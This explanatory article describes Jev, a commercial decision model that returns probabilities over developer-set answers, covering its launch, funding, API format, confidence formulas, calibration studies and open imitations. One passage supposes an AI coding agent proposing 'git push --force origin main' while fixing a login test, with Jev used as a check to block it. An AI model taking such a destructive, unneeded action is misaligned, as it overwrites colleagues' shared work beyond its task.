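# The Jev decision model and its reception among software engineers

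## What Jev is and how engineers came to notice it

Jev is a commercial AI model that reads text but does not generate it. TypeSafe AI, a company in San Francisco, released it on 15 September 2026. A program sends Jev text and questions with possible answers that the developer has set in advance, and Jev returns probabilities for those answers.

Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer on a website that tests Jev and other models, uses a customer complaint as its example. The customer writes that a payout has bounced for the third time in a week and that two contractors need their money by Friday. The support software sends Jev four questions: which of four teams should take the ticket, whether the customer needs a reply today, how frustrated the customer is, and whether this is a refund request. Jev returns probabilities in under half a second: 97% that the ticket belongs with billing,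 89% that the customer needs a reply today, 66% that the customer is "frustrated" on a scale from calm to angry, and 7% that this is a refund request. The software then puts the ticket in the billing queue. The sample code moves a ticket to the front only if the probability for "today" is above 90%, so this ticket would not be moved up.

Thoughtworks, a consultancy that builds software for other companies, published *Jev and the rise of decision models* (2026) on 12 October, just under four weeks after the release. In the post's description, Thoughtworks wrote that Jev was "causing a considerable stir in software engineering circles" and asked what Jev is and how "decision models" differ from the large language models that most people know. A decision model returns a choice, a score or a probability over answers the developer has fixed in advance, rather than text. Thoughtworks had good reason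 to explain Jev, since its clients had probably heard of it and would want to know whether to use it.

### Why programs have trouble with prose

ChatGPT and its competitors run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats with the longer text, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred rounds. This is usually fine when the answer is for a person to read.

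Programs can't do much with free-form text. Jevals gave the same support ticket to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, an LLM, which answered in four bullet points. One of them gave the team as "Billing (handles payouts and payments)". Before software can act on that answer, a developer has to write code that finds the word "Billing", discards the remark in brackets, and still works if the model writes "the billing team" instead. Deutscher (2026), in *Jev creator TypeSafe closes $870M round at $7.5B valuation*, attributes part of Jev's popularity to developers being able to skip this step, which leaves them with less code that might contain mistakes.

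The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because developers can also ask an LLM to answer in a fixed format such as JSON, a standard way of writing labelled values so that a program can read them. TypeSafe's founder acknowledges this in the launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), but objects that generated text can be anything, including well-formed values, so software has to check it each time. Jev's answers don't need this check because they always come from the list. In *Decision models like Jev don’t explain their answers*, Rao (2026) says that developers like this "determinism". The word describes the format better than the content, since Jev always returns one of the listed answers but may return the wrong one.

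*A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model* (Copes, 2026), a programming tutorial published two days after the release, calls Jev "a smart `if` statement". An `if` statement makes a program do one thing if a condition is true, such as an order coming to more than $100, and another if it is false. This works well when a computer can calculate whether the condition is true, but badly when that takes judgement, such as deciding whether a message sounds angry. Copes imagines a form for companies that want to sponsor a newsletter. If Jev gives a probability above 90% that a message is a sponsorship enquiry, and classifies the product as a tool for developers, the code sends the price list. All other messages wait for a person to reply.

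Software that makes judgements of this kind is much older than LLMs. A classifier, such as a spam filter, is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of labels. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled by hand, so adding a label means collecting more examples and training again. Jev works zero-shot, which means it needs only a description of the task and no labelled examples. A developer describes the options in plain words and can change them in the next request. Critics have said that Jev is therefore just a zero-shot classifier, a description Jevals calls "close". LLMs can also classify zero-shot, but TypeSafe offers that ability at speed and at a low price, with a probability on every answer.

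Those probabilities are useful only to the extent that they are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers given a probability of 70% turn out to be right. Almeida bases much of the case for Jev on calibration. If a model does a task correctly 95% of the time but doesn't indicate which cases it got wrong, someone has to check all of them, so the task isn't automated.

### The company and the launch

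Diogo Almeida worked at OpenAI on the research that made language models follow instructions, which led to ChatGPT. *ChatGPT pioneer launches Jev model for programmatic logic* (Daws, 2026) calls him a co-inventor of ChatGPT, and some Chinese coverage credits him with inventing its training method. In his own post, Almeida claims only that he helped build the methods.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Almeida now holds this method partly responsible for the lack of automation. 龙's article *速度快193倍、成本低444倍——只做“选择题”的Jev爆火出圈*, published on 21 September on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports the argument from one of Almeida's talks. Training on people's preferences makes a good assistant, because a person sits at the screen and checks the work, but in automation nobody is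 there to check. Almeida says today's models need a human in the loop because their makers put one there during training. That explanation is weak, because the raters judged training answers, whereas a finished product's need for supervision depends on how often it goes wrong and whether it gives any warning. A calibrated model could at least help with the warning.

Almeida founded TypeSafe in 2024 with Erik Gafni, now its chief technology officer, and Sasha Sheng, its chief operating officer. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a conference page for one of Almeida's talks, Gafni had built production AI systems and Sheng had been a research engineer at Meta. In its first year, the company won one of 80 places in an Amazon programme that drew more than 4,700 applications and gave each start-up up to $1 million in computing credits. Otherwise, it worked in stealth for two years.

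Jev became public on 15 September 2026. (The launch post is dated the 14th, but nearly every other source gives the 15th.) Constantin (2026), in *The fastest-adopted model on Vercel this year cannot write a word*, reports that Jev went into early access that day and that the investment firm DCVC led a $40 million seed round, the first substantial funding a start-up usually raises. Demand then exceeded the company's computing capacity, and the service briefly could not respond normally. By 21 September, 龙 writes, TypeSafe had dropped the waiting list. Anyone could sign up and get $5 of free credit, enough for about 120 million input tokens.

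Within weeks, on 9 October, the company announced another funding round in TypeSafe AI's *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026). It raised $870 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Sequoia Capital and DCVC also took part. TypeSafe then had just over 20 employees.

### Three names for one thing

"Jev" comes from William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When something becomes cheaper to use, people may find so many new uses for it that total consumption rises. TypeSafe is betting on the same effect for machine judgement. *刷屏全球的AI 新顶流Jev，一句话都不说，到底怎么玩？* (虎嗅网, 2026) says the name reflects the idea that cheap intelligence should end up in many tiny real-time decisions instead of a few giant applications.

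TypeSafe presents Jev as the first public member of a category it calls "System One models." The term borrows from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose *Thinking, Fast and Slow* contrasts a quick, intuitive System 1 with a slow, deliberate System 2. In this scheme, an LLM that reasons step by step in writing belongs with System 2.

The term has not caught on much outside the company. The programmer Simon Willison, who writes a widely read blog on LLMs, prefers "decision model" and credits Maggie Appleton with having argued for it on social media. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, says the name helps developers see that Jev is useful for anything they can phrase as a classification task, such as detecting spam, suggesting labels or ranking a list. The name "System One" does not indicate this. Thoughtworks and Rao both adopted "decision model". So did Zinner (2026),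 in *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)*, who uses it for a model that takes a situation and a set of options and returns one option, or a probability for each. Even this name slightly overstates what Jev does. In Copes's sponsor form, the model supplies a number, and the developer's code determines whether to send the price list.

### What the adoption figures count

The most quoted early figure comes from Vercel, a company that hosts websites and runs a gateway through which developers can reach many firms' AI models. Constantin reports that Jev reached 13% of Vercel's paid teams within 24 hours of its launch. Constantin's headline describes this as the fastest adoption on Vercel this year, while the summary beneath it describes it as the fastest in the gateway's history. Either would be remarkable for an unknown company. But the 13% presumably counts every team that sent Jev at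 least one request, and it doesn't show how many requests they sent or whether they came back the next day. A gateway is also designed to make trying another model easy, and Vercel's customers are mostly web developers, who try new tools more readily than, say, banks do.

Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) gives another count, more than 3,000 repositories exploring Jev in its first five days on GitHub, the site where programmers publish code. A repository can hold anything from a product to a joke, and plenty of that week's were jokes. Willison collected several. Kyle Pena's jevchat turns Jev into a chatbot, a terrible one by Willison's account, by repeatedly asking it which symbol should come next in the reply. An LLM generates text in roughly the same way, but much more directly. Fatih Kadir Akın used Jev to rebuild left-pad, a small, famous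 piece of code that adds spaces to the front of a text. His program asks Jev how many spaces to add, which requires subtraction, although TypeSafe's documentation warns that Jev can't do arithmetic. Andy Gayton had Jev play the puzzle game 2048.

By 21 September, six days after the launch, other people had started copying the model. Willison mentions Kev, an imitation of Jev built on Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). A benchmark for comparing "Jev-class" models was also online by then. Copies take more effort than jokes, so they are somewhat better evidence that engineers took the idea seriously, but they don't show that engineers were relying on Jev itself.

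On 17 September, the web developer argyleink (2026) declared an infatuation with Jev in *Jev* and thought it might be "a next-gen programming model". Three days later, Jackson (2026) asked everyone to calm down in *How Jev is teaching the world about software engineering again*. In Jackson's view, the excitement was about ordinary software engineering, which means breaking a problem into parts, using the most effective tool for each, and not giving an LLM work that plain code does reliably. argyleink liked that code controls the workflow while the AI handles narrow decisions, which is the same habit Jackson says programmers had forgotten.

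On 23 September, Voss (2026) described the AI community as "in uproar" in *Will TypeSafe's Jev Change How We Build AI Applications?* The business press began covering Jev in October. In *Jev, an AI for making quick decisions, has been a viral hit*, written for Fortune on 8 October, Shao (2026) reported that OpenAI, Almeida's former employer, wanted a share of the success. On 11 October, Goldstuck (2026) remarked in *Decision engines are the next big hype* that the giants of AI had needed only weeks to follow a small start-up into the category. Rao still found decision models "hot right now" on 7 November, when Cloudflare's and OpenAI's products were listed beside Jev. The interest had lasted nearly two months, a long time for a developer craze, though by November it was in the category as much as in Jev.

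The largest numbers come from TypeSafe, and they are the hardest to interpret. TypeSafe said in its funding announcement that a third of the Fortune 500 are "getting their Jev on". Deutscher restates this as a third having adopted the model, which is a stronger claim, because a company could fit TypeSafe's phrase if one team there had opened an account. TypeSafe declined to name these customers, according to 潘's *a16z领投，AI决策模型Jev爆火数周即完成8.7亿融资，估值75亿美元*, which is also on Wallstreetcn and draws on a Bloomberg report. The same article reports that Jev passed a million users within days of the launch.

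Zinner, who writes the newsletter Future Shock, may be an example of such a user. Zinner signed up for early access out of curiosity and thought of three possible uses. One, picking relevant stories for the newsletter, was straightforward and could be tested against past records. The other two needed exploring before anyone could say whether they were worth building.

The closest available measure of Jev's actual use is the volume of text it processes. TypeSafe says that Jev processes trillions of tokens a day and that the company makes a profit after operating costs, but it has not disclosed its revenue. At the list price of $0.042 per million tokens, a trillion tokens brings in $42,000. Three trillion a day would bring in about $46 million a year if every customer paid that price. That would be a lot for a company of twenty-odd people a few weeks after a launch, but very little relative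 to a valuation of $7.5 billion. Volume can also overstate regular use, because one customer running an old archive through the model once can account for a great deal of it. 虎嗅网 reports that Vercel replaced an OpenAI classifier with Jev, and TypeSafe claims to have saved customers millions of dollars in production. But nobody has published how many of September's users were still sending requests a month or two later.

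TypeSafe is at least planning for long-term customers now. In mid-October it released version 1.14.0, the newest version it has announced, and promised small improvements throughout, with the largest gain in languages other than English. The announcement, TypeSafe AI's *Jev*, also introduces experimental support for images and longer texts. The settings that enable these features have "danger zone" in their names because the company won't vouch for them in production. The older version, 1.13.0, will stay available for a while, and TypeSafe intends to give 60 days' warning before formally deprecating it.

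## What a program sends and what it gets back

A program reaches Jev through an API, an internet address that takes requests from software and returns replies in a set format. Each request contains the material that Jev should judge, which TypeSafe calls the state, and one or more questions about it. For the support ticket about failed payouts, a shortened request in the format that Copes documents looks like this:

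```json
{
  "model": "jev-latest",
  "state": {
    "subject": "Payouts failing again",
    "message": "Third payout this week bounced with error PAYOUT_REJECTED. ..."
  },
  "questions": {
    "team": {
      "type": "choice",
      "instructions": "Which team should handle this ticket?",
      "criteria": {
        "technical": "Bugs, outages and error messages in the product",
        "billing": "Payments, payouts, invoices and refunds",
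        "sales": "Pricing questions, upgrades and new contracts",
        "account": "Login, access and plan changes"
      }
    },
    "today": {
      "type": "noul",
      "instructions": "Does the customer need a reply today?"
    },
    "mood": {
      "type": "score",
      "instructions": "How frustrated is the customer?",
      "criteria": ["Calm", "Mildly annoyed", "Frustrated", "Angry"]
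    },
    "refund": {
      "type": "noul",
      "instructions": "Is the customer asking for a refund?"
    }
  }
}
```

The state here is a set of named values, but Willison notes that it can also be a single string of text or a list of strings. Jevals gives the limit for the state and the longest question combined as about 32,000 tokens, very roughly 24,000 English words. Jev takes only text, apart from the experimental features in version 1.14.0.

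The programmer makes up a name for each question, such as `team` or `mood`, and the answer comes back under the same name. The instructions contain the question, and the criteria contain the possible answers. In a choice question, each answer has a short name for the code and a description for Jev.

The descriptions matter a good deal because they are Jev's only information about how the company divides its work. This ticket is about a payout, which the list assigns to billing, but it also quotes an error message, which the list assigns to the technical team. Jev put 97% on billing. Whether that is right depends on which team handles rejected payouts. If the engineers do, the programmer has to write that into the description of `technical`.

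The reply contains `billing` as the answer to `team`, along with a probability for each of the four teams. It also contains 0.89 for `today`, 2.34 for `mood` and 0.07 for `refund`. In the Jevals sample, ordinary code then chooses the queue and sorts the waiting tickets by `mood`, but does not use the `refund` answer. The 90% rule for urgent tickets is the line `if (today > 0.9) replyFirst()`. The 0.9 is not part of the request, so the programmer could lower it to 0.85 and apply the new rule to old answers without calling Jev again.

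The reply also includes the model version. In Copes's example, the request specifies `jev-latest` and the reply comes from `jev-1.13.0`. The version is worth storing with the answer because the same ticket may get different numbers after an update.

### Choice, noul and score

A choice question has up to 255 unordered options. TypeSafe says that for long lists, Jev first scores each option independently and then chooses. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 28 papers from the first nine days after the launch and found none that tested this procedure.

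The probabilities in a choice always add up to 1, even when none of the options fits, so a high probability means only that an option fits better than the others. Suppose a journalist writes to the support address to ask for an interview. None of the four teams handles that, but Jev still divides the whole probability among them. It could return 80% for sales just because sales fits slightly less badly than the other three.

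Jevals therefore advises adding an "other" option, which can take the probability when none of the other options fits. Copes's sponsor form has one called `unrelated`, for anything not aimed at developers. A program can also ask a separate yes/no question for each team. Those probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so all four can be low for the journalist, and two can be high for a ticket that concerns both billing and the engineers.

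A noul is a yes/no question, and its answer is a single number, the probability of yes. The open model in *ThinkJev* (2026), which accepts requests in TypeSafe's format but is independent of the company, treats a noul as a choice between "true" and "false". Answers near 0.5 are the uncertain ones, while a low number, such as the 0.07 for a refund request, is a fairly firm no. It is easy to mistake a low number for an uncertain answer, and code that sends every answer below 0.9 to a person would send nearly all the clear noes too.

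A score question has between 2 and 10 levels, which the programmer lists in order. Jev gives each level a probability, and the score is the average level weighted by those probabilities. With n levels numbered from 0 and a probability pᵢ for level i:

score = 0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + (n − 1) × pₙ₋₁

In an example from Jevals, a restaurant's food was fine and its service was slow, but the view made up for it. On a scale from 0 to 3 (negative, mixed, positive, glowing), Jev put 0.69 on "mixed" and 0.31 on "positive". The score is 1 × 0.69 + 2 × 0.31 = 1.31, about a third of the way from mixed to positive.

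The same sum, worked backwards, gives the other probabilities for the support ticket. Jev put 0.66 on "frustrated", which is level 2, so that level contributes 1.32 to the score of 2.34. The remaining 0.34 of probability must contribute the other 1.02, which is possible only if all of it is on level 3, "angry", since 3 × 0.34 = 1.02. Jev therefore gave about a one-in-three chance that the customer was angry and practically none that the customer was calm or mildly annoyed.

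Because the score is an average, very different sets of probabilities can produce the same one, as Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues note in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026). If Jev split its probability evenly between calm and frustrated, the score would be 1, the number for "mildly annoyed", even though Jev gave that level a probability of zero. The average also treats the steps between levels as equal, so going from calm to mildly annoyed counts as much as going from frustrated to angry. This hardly matters for sorting a queue, but it is safer to read the probabilities as well when something depends on the exact score.

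### What the confidence number measures

Choice and score answers come with one more number, called confidence. For a choice with K options, of which the likeliest has the probability p_max, the formula is:

confidence = (K × p_max − 1) / (K − 1)

The confidence is 0 when Jev gives each of the K options the same probability, 1/K, and 1 when it gives all the probability to one option. For the ticket's four teams, the confidence is (4 × 0.97 − 1) / 3 = 0.96.

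*To Make, or to Buy* (Parikh, 2026) includes a real reply that can be used to check the formula. A diner praises some curly fries, and the question is whether the diner is lukewarm, happy or thrilled. Jev returned probabilities of 0, 0.51 and 0.49, with a confidence of 0.27. The formula gives (3 × 0.51 − 1) / 2 = 0.265, which rounds to 0.27.

This was a score question, however, and scores have their own confidence formula, which Imperatrice and colleagues set out. It divides the average distance of the probability from the most likely level by the average distance from the middle of the scale when all levels are equally likely, then subtracts the result from 1. For the fries, the most likely level is "happy", and 0.49 of the probability lies one step away, so the average distance is 0.49. If all three levels were equally likely, the average distance from the middle would be 2/3. The confidence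 is therefore 1 − 0.49 / (2/3) = 0.265, the same result as before. The two formulas agree whenever the middle of three levels is the most likely, because both other levels are then one step away.

The two formulas give different results when the probability is split between opposite ends of the scale. If Jev had put 0.49 on "lukewarm" and 0.51 on "thrilled", the choice formula would still give 0.265. But the average distance would be 0.98, and the score formula would give a negative number, which TypeSafe replaces with 0. That seems right, since a split between lukewarm and thrilled leaves more uncertainty about the diner's opinion than a split between happy and thrilled.

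A two-option question that Imperatrice and colleagues asked hundreds of times provides a better test of the choice formula. With the options in one order, the likelier option had an average probability of 97.15%. The formula gives a confidence of 94.3% for that probability, and the measured average confidence was 94.28%. With the order reversed, the formula's result was within a fifth of a percentage point of the measured average.

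One published example doesn't match the formula. An unofficial Japanese guide reproduces the quick-start reply from TypeSafe AI's documentation, in which three teams have probabilities of 0.840, 0.159 and 0.001. The reply lists the confidence as 0.596, but the formula gives 0.76. The example may be left over from an earlier version, because its probabilities have three decimal places, whereas the early studies that Tang and Zheng reviewed found probabilities in steps of 0.01. To be safe, a programmer can calculate confidence from the probabilities instead of using the returned value.

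If Jev's probabilities are calibrated, the chance that the top answer is right is the top probability, which is 51% for the fries, not the confidence of 0.27. Confidence measures how far the top probability is above an even split, which depends on the number of options. A top probability of 60% gives a confidence of 0.20 with two options, 0.47 with four and 0.56 with ten. Adding a few absurd options that get no probability would raise the confidence without changing the top probability. For the same reason, using a single confidence threshold for questions with different numbers of options is a bad idea.

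The formula also leaves out the second-highest probability. With three options, the confidence is 0.25 both when the top two are nearly tied at 0.50 and 0.49 and when the top option leads clearly, with 0.50 against 0.25 for each of the others. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026), which tests Jev on patient records, gives the same formula but uses the returned probabilities to examine how far to trust the answers, which is the better practice.

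All this assumes that the probabilities are sound. In a two-option question, Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev which statement is more probable: that a person has a certain job, or that the person has that job and also belongs to an activist group. The longer statement can't be more probable, because everyone it describes also fits the shorter one. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the well-known version of this puzzle, but wrongly in all 500 responses to an adapted version. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was about 95%, almost the same as when it sent the ticket to billing.

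### Combining the answers

TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, the opening page of its documentation, says that Jev evaluates every question in parallel and in isolation. Its answer about the customer's mood does not affect its answer about whether the customer needs a reply today. A programmer can add a fifth question without affecting the answers to the first four, and doing so adds little time. Tang and Zheng cite a study of contracts in which asking for 17 labels at once instead of one raised the median response time from 1.15 to 1.22 seconds.

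Because Jev answers each question in isolation, questions can't build on one another. A program can't include "If so, how large a refund?" as a follow-up, for example. It has to wait for the first reply and send a new request, or ask every possible follow-up at once and discard the answers that don't apply. The answers can also contradict each other. Jev could return one answer that assigns a ticket to sales and another that says the customer has no interest in buying anything, and only the programmer's code could catch the contradiction.

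TypeSafe presents the isolation as a reason to keep questions small. Its documentation uses the example of a start-up's pitch to investors, and recommends that a program ask about market size, technical feasibility and differentiation separately and combine the scores with its own formula, rather than ask Jev to rate the whole pitch. If the investors later decide that feasibility matters more, the programmer changes one number in the code. Before combining scores from scales of different lengths, the program needs to convert them to a common scale. The ticket's score of 2.34 is 78% of the maximum on a scale that runs to 3, but would be 26% on a ten-level scale, which runs to 9.

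Small questions can get clearer answers than a single large one, as a request recorded by Jevals shows. An AI coding agent that has been told to fix a failing login test proposes to run `git push --force origin main`, which replaces the main shared copy of the code with the agent's own. Asked whether to run the command, ask a person or block it, Jev gave 0.50 to asking and 0.49 to blocking, so it barely favored one over the other. Its answers to three nouls in the same request were much clearer. Jev put the probability at 0.91 that the command could overwrite other people's work, 0.98 that it sends something over the network, and only 0.23 that the task requires it. A programmer can turn these answers into a rule, such as blocking any command that is probably destructive and probably unnecessary. Colleagues can then read the rule in the code and dispute it, which they couldn't do with the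 two nearly equal scores.

Combining the probabilities themselves is harder. The chance that the command is unnecessary is 1 − 0.23 = 0.77, and multiplying this by 0.91 gives a 70% chance that it is both destructive and unnecessary. That calculation is valid only if the two properties are independent. Jev answers the two questions separately, but destructive commands may well be unnecessary more often than harmless ones. If independence isn't assumed, the joint chance could be anywhere from 68% to 77%. That range is narrow enough not to matter here, but with two probabilities of 0.5 it would be 0 to 50%.

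A program can instead ask Jev directly whether the command is both destructive and unnecessary, but the answer calls for caution. In the activist group example, Jev rated a combination as more probable than one of its parts. In a follow-up with 30 such tasks, Imperatrice and colleagues found the same error in 54% of 15,000 responses.

### No type errors, but plenty of room for wrong answers

In programming, a type is the kind of value a piece of code expects, such as a number or one of four team names. A type error occurs when the code gets something else. Almeida says Jev never makes type errors, that a single counter-example would disprove this, and that such an example is mathematically impossible.

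In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested Jev and two open-weight imitations and found a type-error rate of 0% in every condition, which supports the claim. They don't credit the models for this, because it follows from how such a system builds its output. The system can assign probability only to the options on the list, so its answer would be on the list even if it picked at random.

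The guarantee is also less unusual than Almeida's comparison with LLMs suggests. Software can restrict an LLM at each step to the tokens a format allows, and Tang and Zheng point out that such software already guaranteed correctly formatted output before Jev appeared. The guarantee covers only replies that arrive, so a program still needs a plan for when the service is down or too slow.

Almeida's other claim, that Jev "can't hallucinate", is more doubtful. An LLM hallucinates when it presents something made up as fact, such as a court case that never took place. Jev can't make up a court case, or a fifth support team, because it has no way to write one. The claim is true in that narrow sense, which is useful to a programmer. But hallucinations do harm because people believe false statements, and Jev can still pick a false answer from a valid list. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested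 on 1,232 banking support messages*, found that even the answers to which Jev gave a probability of 1.0 were right only 97.5% of the time, so a program can't use the probability to tell which of them are wrong.

Sun and colleagues show that Jev can return a valid answer that contradicts the programmer's definitions. They took 1,200 questions with two options, each with a name and a definition. In one set, `no` was defined as "No human attention is warranted" and `yes` meant that a person should look. They then swapped the two definitions. A model that follows the definitions should switch to the other name and so keep its decision, but Jev changed its decision on 32.5% of the questions. When the options had the neutral names `0` and `1`, the same swap changed only 2.08% of decisions, not much more than the difference between two identical runs, which was at most 1.33%. So in many cases Jev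 was following the word "yes" instead of its definition.

Option names in real software often fit their descriptions loosely, even if no sensible programmer would define "yes" as no. An option called `technical`, for example, may cover rejected payouts because of a reorganisation years ago. A type check can't catch the mistake this can cause. If only that company's engineers could fix the customer's payouts, `billing` at 97% would still be a valid answer, but the ticket would sit in the wrong queue while the two contractors waited for their money.

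## How a model can answer without writing text

Jev can assign `billing` a probability of 97% without writing the word. TypeSafe has explained very little about how Jev does this, but the developers of several open-weight copies have published their methods for building models that do the same. Nobody outside TypeSafe knows which of these methods is closest to Jev's.

### What TypeSafe has disclosed

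In the launch post, Almeida names three new components: a model architecture, a "parallel sampler" and a training method, Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD). An architecture is the arrangement of calculations inside a neural network. In an LLM, the sampler is the code that picks tokens one at a time. Almeida writes that Jev instead produces all its outputs in a single query. This description fits what customers observe, but it isn't detailed enough for anyone to reproduce the model.

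Almeida, who runs TypeSafe AI, contrasts RLCD with reinforcement learning from human feedback and with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, such as the result of a maths problem. In an October interview, Almeida argued for replacing both methods because human feedback ruins a model's probabilities by pushing it towards the one answer people most want to hear, and RLVR suits only tasks where a program can check the result. Almeida also said that training on customers' requests is a bad idea, because a few popular uses make up most of the traffic and a model trained on it would fit today's software too closely and cope less well with future software. Almeida would rather look for gaps in Jev's abilities and fill those.

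TypeSafe has not published Jev's size, architecture, training data or the reward formula that scores answers during RLCD. Botmonster Tech found no model card (the document where developers usually describe a model's training and limits), no weights and no scores on public benchmarks. Every account uses the same weights, so customers can't train Jev further on their own examples. Outsiders can therefore study Jev only through its replies, and Tang and Zheng conclude that the early research can neither confirm nor refute the company's claims about the architecture.

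Some writers have guessed at Jev's design. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, states as fact that Jev is built around a transformer encoder, a kind of network that reads a whole text at once and was not designed to write. That may be right, but TypeSafe hasn't published this detail. The company has said that Jev is "neither small nor an LLM", whereas Willison calls it a variant on the usual LLM format. The two descriptions may not conflict, because if TypeSafe started from an LLM and removed its ability to write, people could reasonably disagree about whether the result is still an LLM.

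### Option probabilities from an ordinary LLM

An ordinary LLM can produce Jev's kind of answer without a new architecture. In the support ticket example, now reduced to three teams, a program puts the ticket, the question and the options (A for technical, B for billing, C for sales) into a prompt and asks for only the letter. The LLM then does one forward pass, a single run of the input through the network, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software looks up the scores for A, B and C and stops, where it would normally use the scores to pick a token and start generating text.

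Suppose the three scores are 2, 5 and 1 (invented numbers). To get probabilities, the program raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which is 158.52:

| Code | Team | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | technical | 2 | 7.39 | 0.047 |
| B | billing | 5 | 148.41 | 0.936 |
| C | sales | 1 | 2.72 | 0.017 |

This calculation is the softmax, which LLMs already use across their whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. B is 3 points ahead of A, so it is e³, or about 20, times as probable. Adding 10 to all three scores would not change the probabilities.

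The program keeps only the probabilities of the letters and discards those of all other tokens, such as a "The" that would begin a sentence. It then scales up the letters' probabilities until they add up to 1. This is harmless if the letters already had nearly all the probability. If they had only 20%, the LLM was probably about to write something else, and the rescaled numbers would describe the unlikely case in which it answered with a letter.

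In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) compared Jev with two open-weight LLMs, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B, on identical requests. They gave each option a single-token code, using "Yes" and "No" for nouls, digits for the levels of a score, and letters for lists, with two-letter codes for lists of more than 26 options. On the typical question, Qwen assigned 99.7% of its probability to the valid codes, and Gemma assigned almost all of its probability to them. The share was at least 93% on 99% of questions, so rescaling the valid codes' probabilities to add up to 100% discarded little.

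The Bonn team could therefore calculate everything Jev returns, including the confidence number, from models trained for chat. Jev still scored higher than Qwen on 27 of the 37 datasets. If Jev uses this method, TypeSafe has either a better underlying model or better training for the purpose.

The method is several years old. Tang and Zheng trace it to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which popularized comparing the probabilities of possible answers without training the model for the task. They also list faults that researchers had found before Jev came out. The probabilities can shift with the order and wording of the options, and the option with the highest score can differ from the answer the LLM would write.

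### How the open copies work

*JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 openly released decision models from seven architecture families. The models accept much the same requests but differ in the readout, the step that turns the network's internal numbers into a score for each option.

SemIf-4B has the simplest design. It is a small Qwen model with its original weights, and it answers using the scores of the option letters, as in the example above. JevLite also uses the letter scores, but its developers trained it for the task with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

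After training the model, JevLite's developers also applied temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by the same number before the softmax. With a temperature of 2, the invented scores become 1, 2.5 and 0.5, and the probability of billing falls from 94% to 74%. Billing remains the top answer because dividing the scores by a positive number never changes their order. A developer can therefore correct a model that regularly gives its top answer too high a probability, without changing any of its decisions.

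Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) describe a decision model, *this-that-model-1.0*, in which each question ends at a fixed position in the text, called the answer slot. A neural network of this kind keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for each position and updates it layer by layer. The model compares the final vector at the slot with the vectors of the option codes, so one forward pass can answer every question in the request. The developers trained all of its nearly two billion parameters on a single laptop graphics card.

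They also reordered the input to save work. A company may ask the same questions about a million tickets. If the questions come before the ticket, the software can process them once and reuse the result. For questions totaling 500 tokens, this saves nearly 500 million tokens of processing.

*GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) replaces Qwen3.8-27B's output layer, which scores the whole vocabulary, with a head that scores only 255 option codes. The new head began as a copy of the rows that scored those codes in Qwen, and training then adjusted it.

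The developers also changed the direction in which information flows. In an LLM, a causal mask lets the vector for each token draw only on earlier tokens, because the later ones don't exist yet when the model is writing. A decision model has the whole text from the start, so it doesn't need this restriction, which also makes it process the ticket before it has any information about the options. GLiDE drops the mask in 16 of its 64 layers.

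GLiDE's developers tried to give it the benefit of written reasoning without the wait. They first trained a Qwen model, the teacher, to answer either directly or after reasoning in writing. They then trained GLiDE to copy the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher's direct answer had a probability of at least 80%, GLiDE's target was the direct answer. Otherwise, the target was the average of the probabilities before and after reasoning. For example, if the teacher gave billing 60% directly and 90% after reasoning, GLiDE would learn to give it 75% directly. Matching the teacher had a weight of 0.7 in training, and matching the correct label had a weight of 0.3. Later stages added other teachers and more data, and GLiDE led one of the public rankings in October.

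*kev* (2026), a post on a Korean programming forum, explains how Kev's developer attached a pointer head to a Qwen model so that it could choose between options without using letters. The head compares the vector of a special decision token with a vector for each option and gives the best match the highest score. Kev processes the state and all the questions as one long sequence, but a mask stops information from passing between questions. This matches the claim that Jev evaluates each question in isolation. Cheng and colleagues' model never writes an answer into the text, so one answer can't depend on another, but it can depend on the wording of the other questions. Kev's training uses LoRA and can run on a MacBook.

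Laya starts from an encoder, ModernBERT-large, instead of an LLM. It places a marker token at each option, and after one pass the vector at each marker gives that option's score. The papers in Tang and Zheng's review don't report how Laya's developers trained it, but the training of the smallest GLiDE model is public. That model is also an encoder, with 0.4 billion parameters, and it learned to reproduce the 27-billion-parameter version's probabilities on 3.4 million questions.

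*Jeva* (2026), one of the more unusual designs, stores the options in a memory that it can reuse between requests. It also gives a probability that none of the options fits, which Jev does only if the programmer adds an "other" option.

The evidence so far suggests that accuracy depends on training and the underlying model rather than on which of these designs is used. In an experiment by Yu and Yao, described by Tang and Zheng, a special head was no more accurate than plain letter scores when the model, data and amount of training were the same. After training on questions with at most four options, the head also did badly on questions with eight. A comparison by Allahyar and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Drex Max, from another company, starts from the same Qwen model as GLiDE and makes the same two changes to it, but scored 4.92 points lower on the same hidden tests. Removing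 the mask raised GLiDE's development score from 60.42 to 61.78, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

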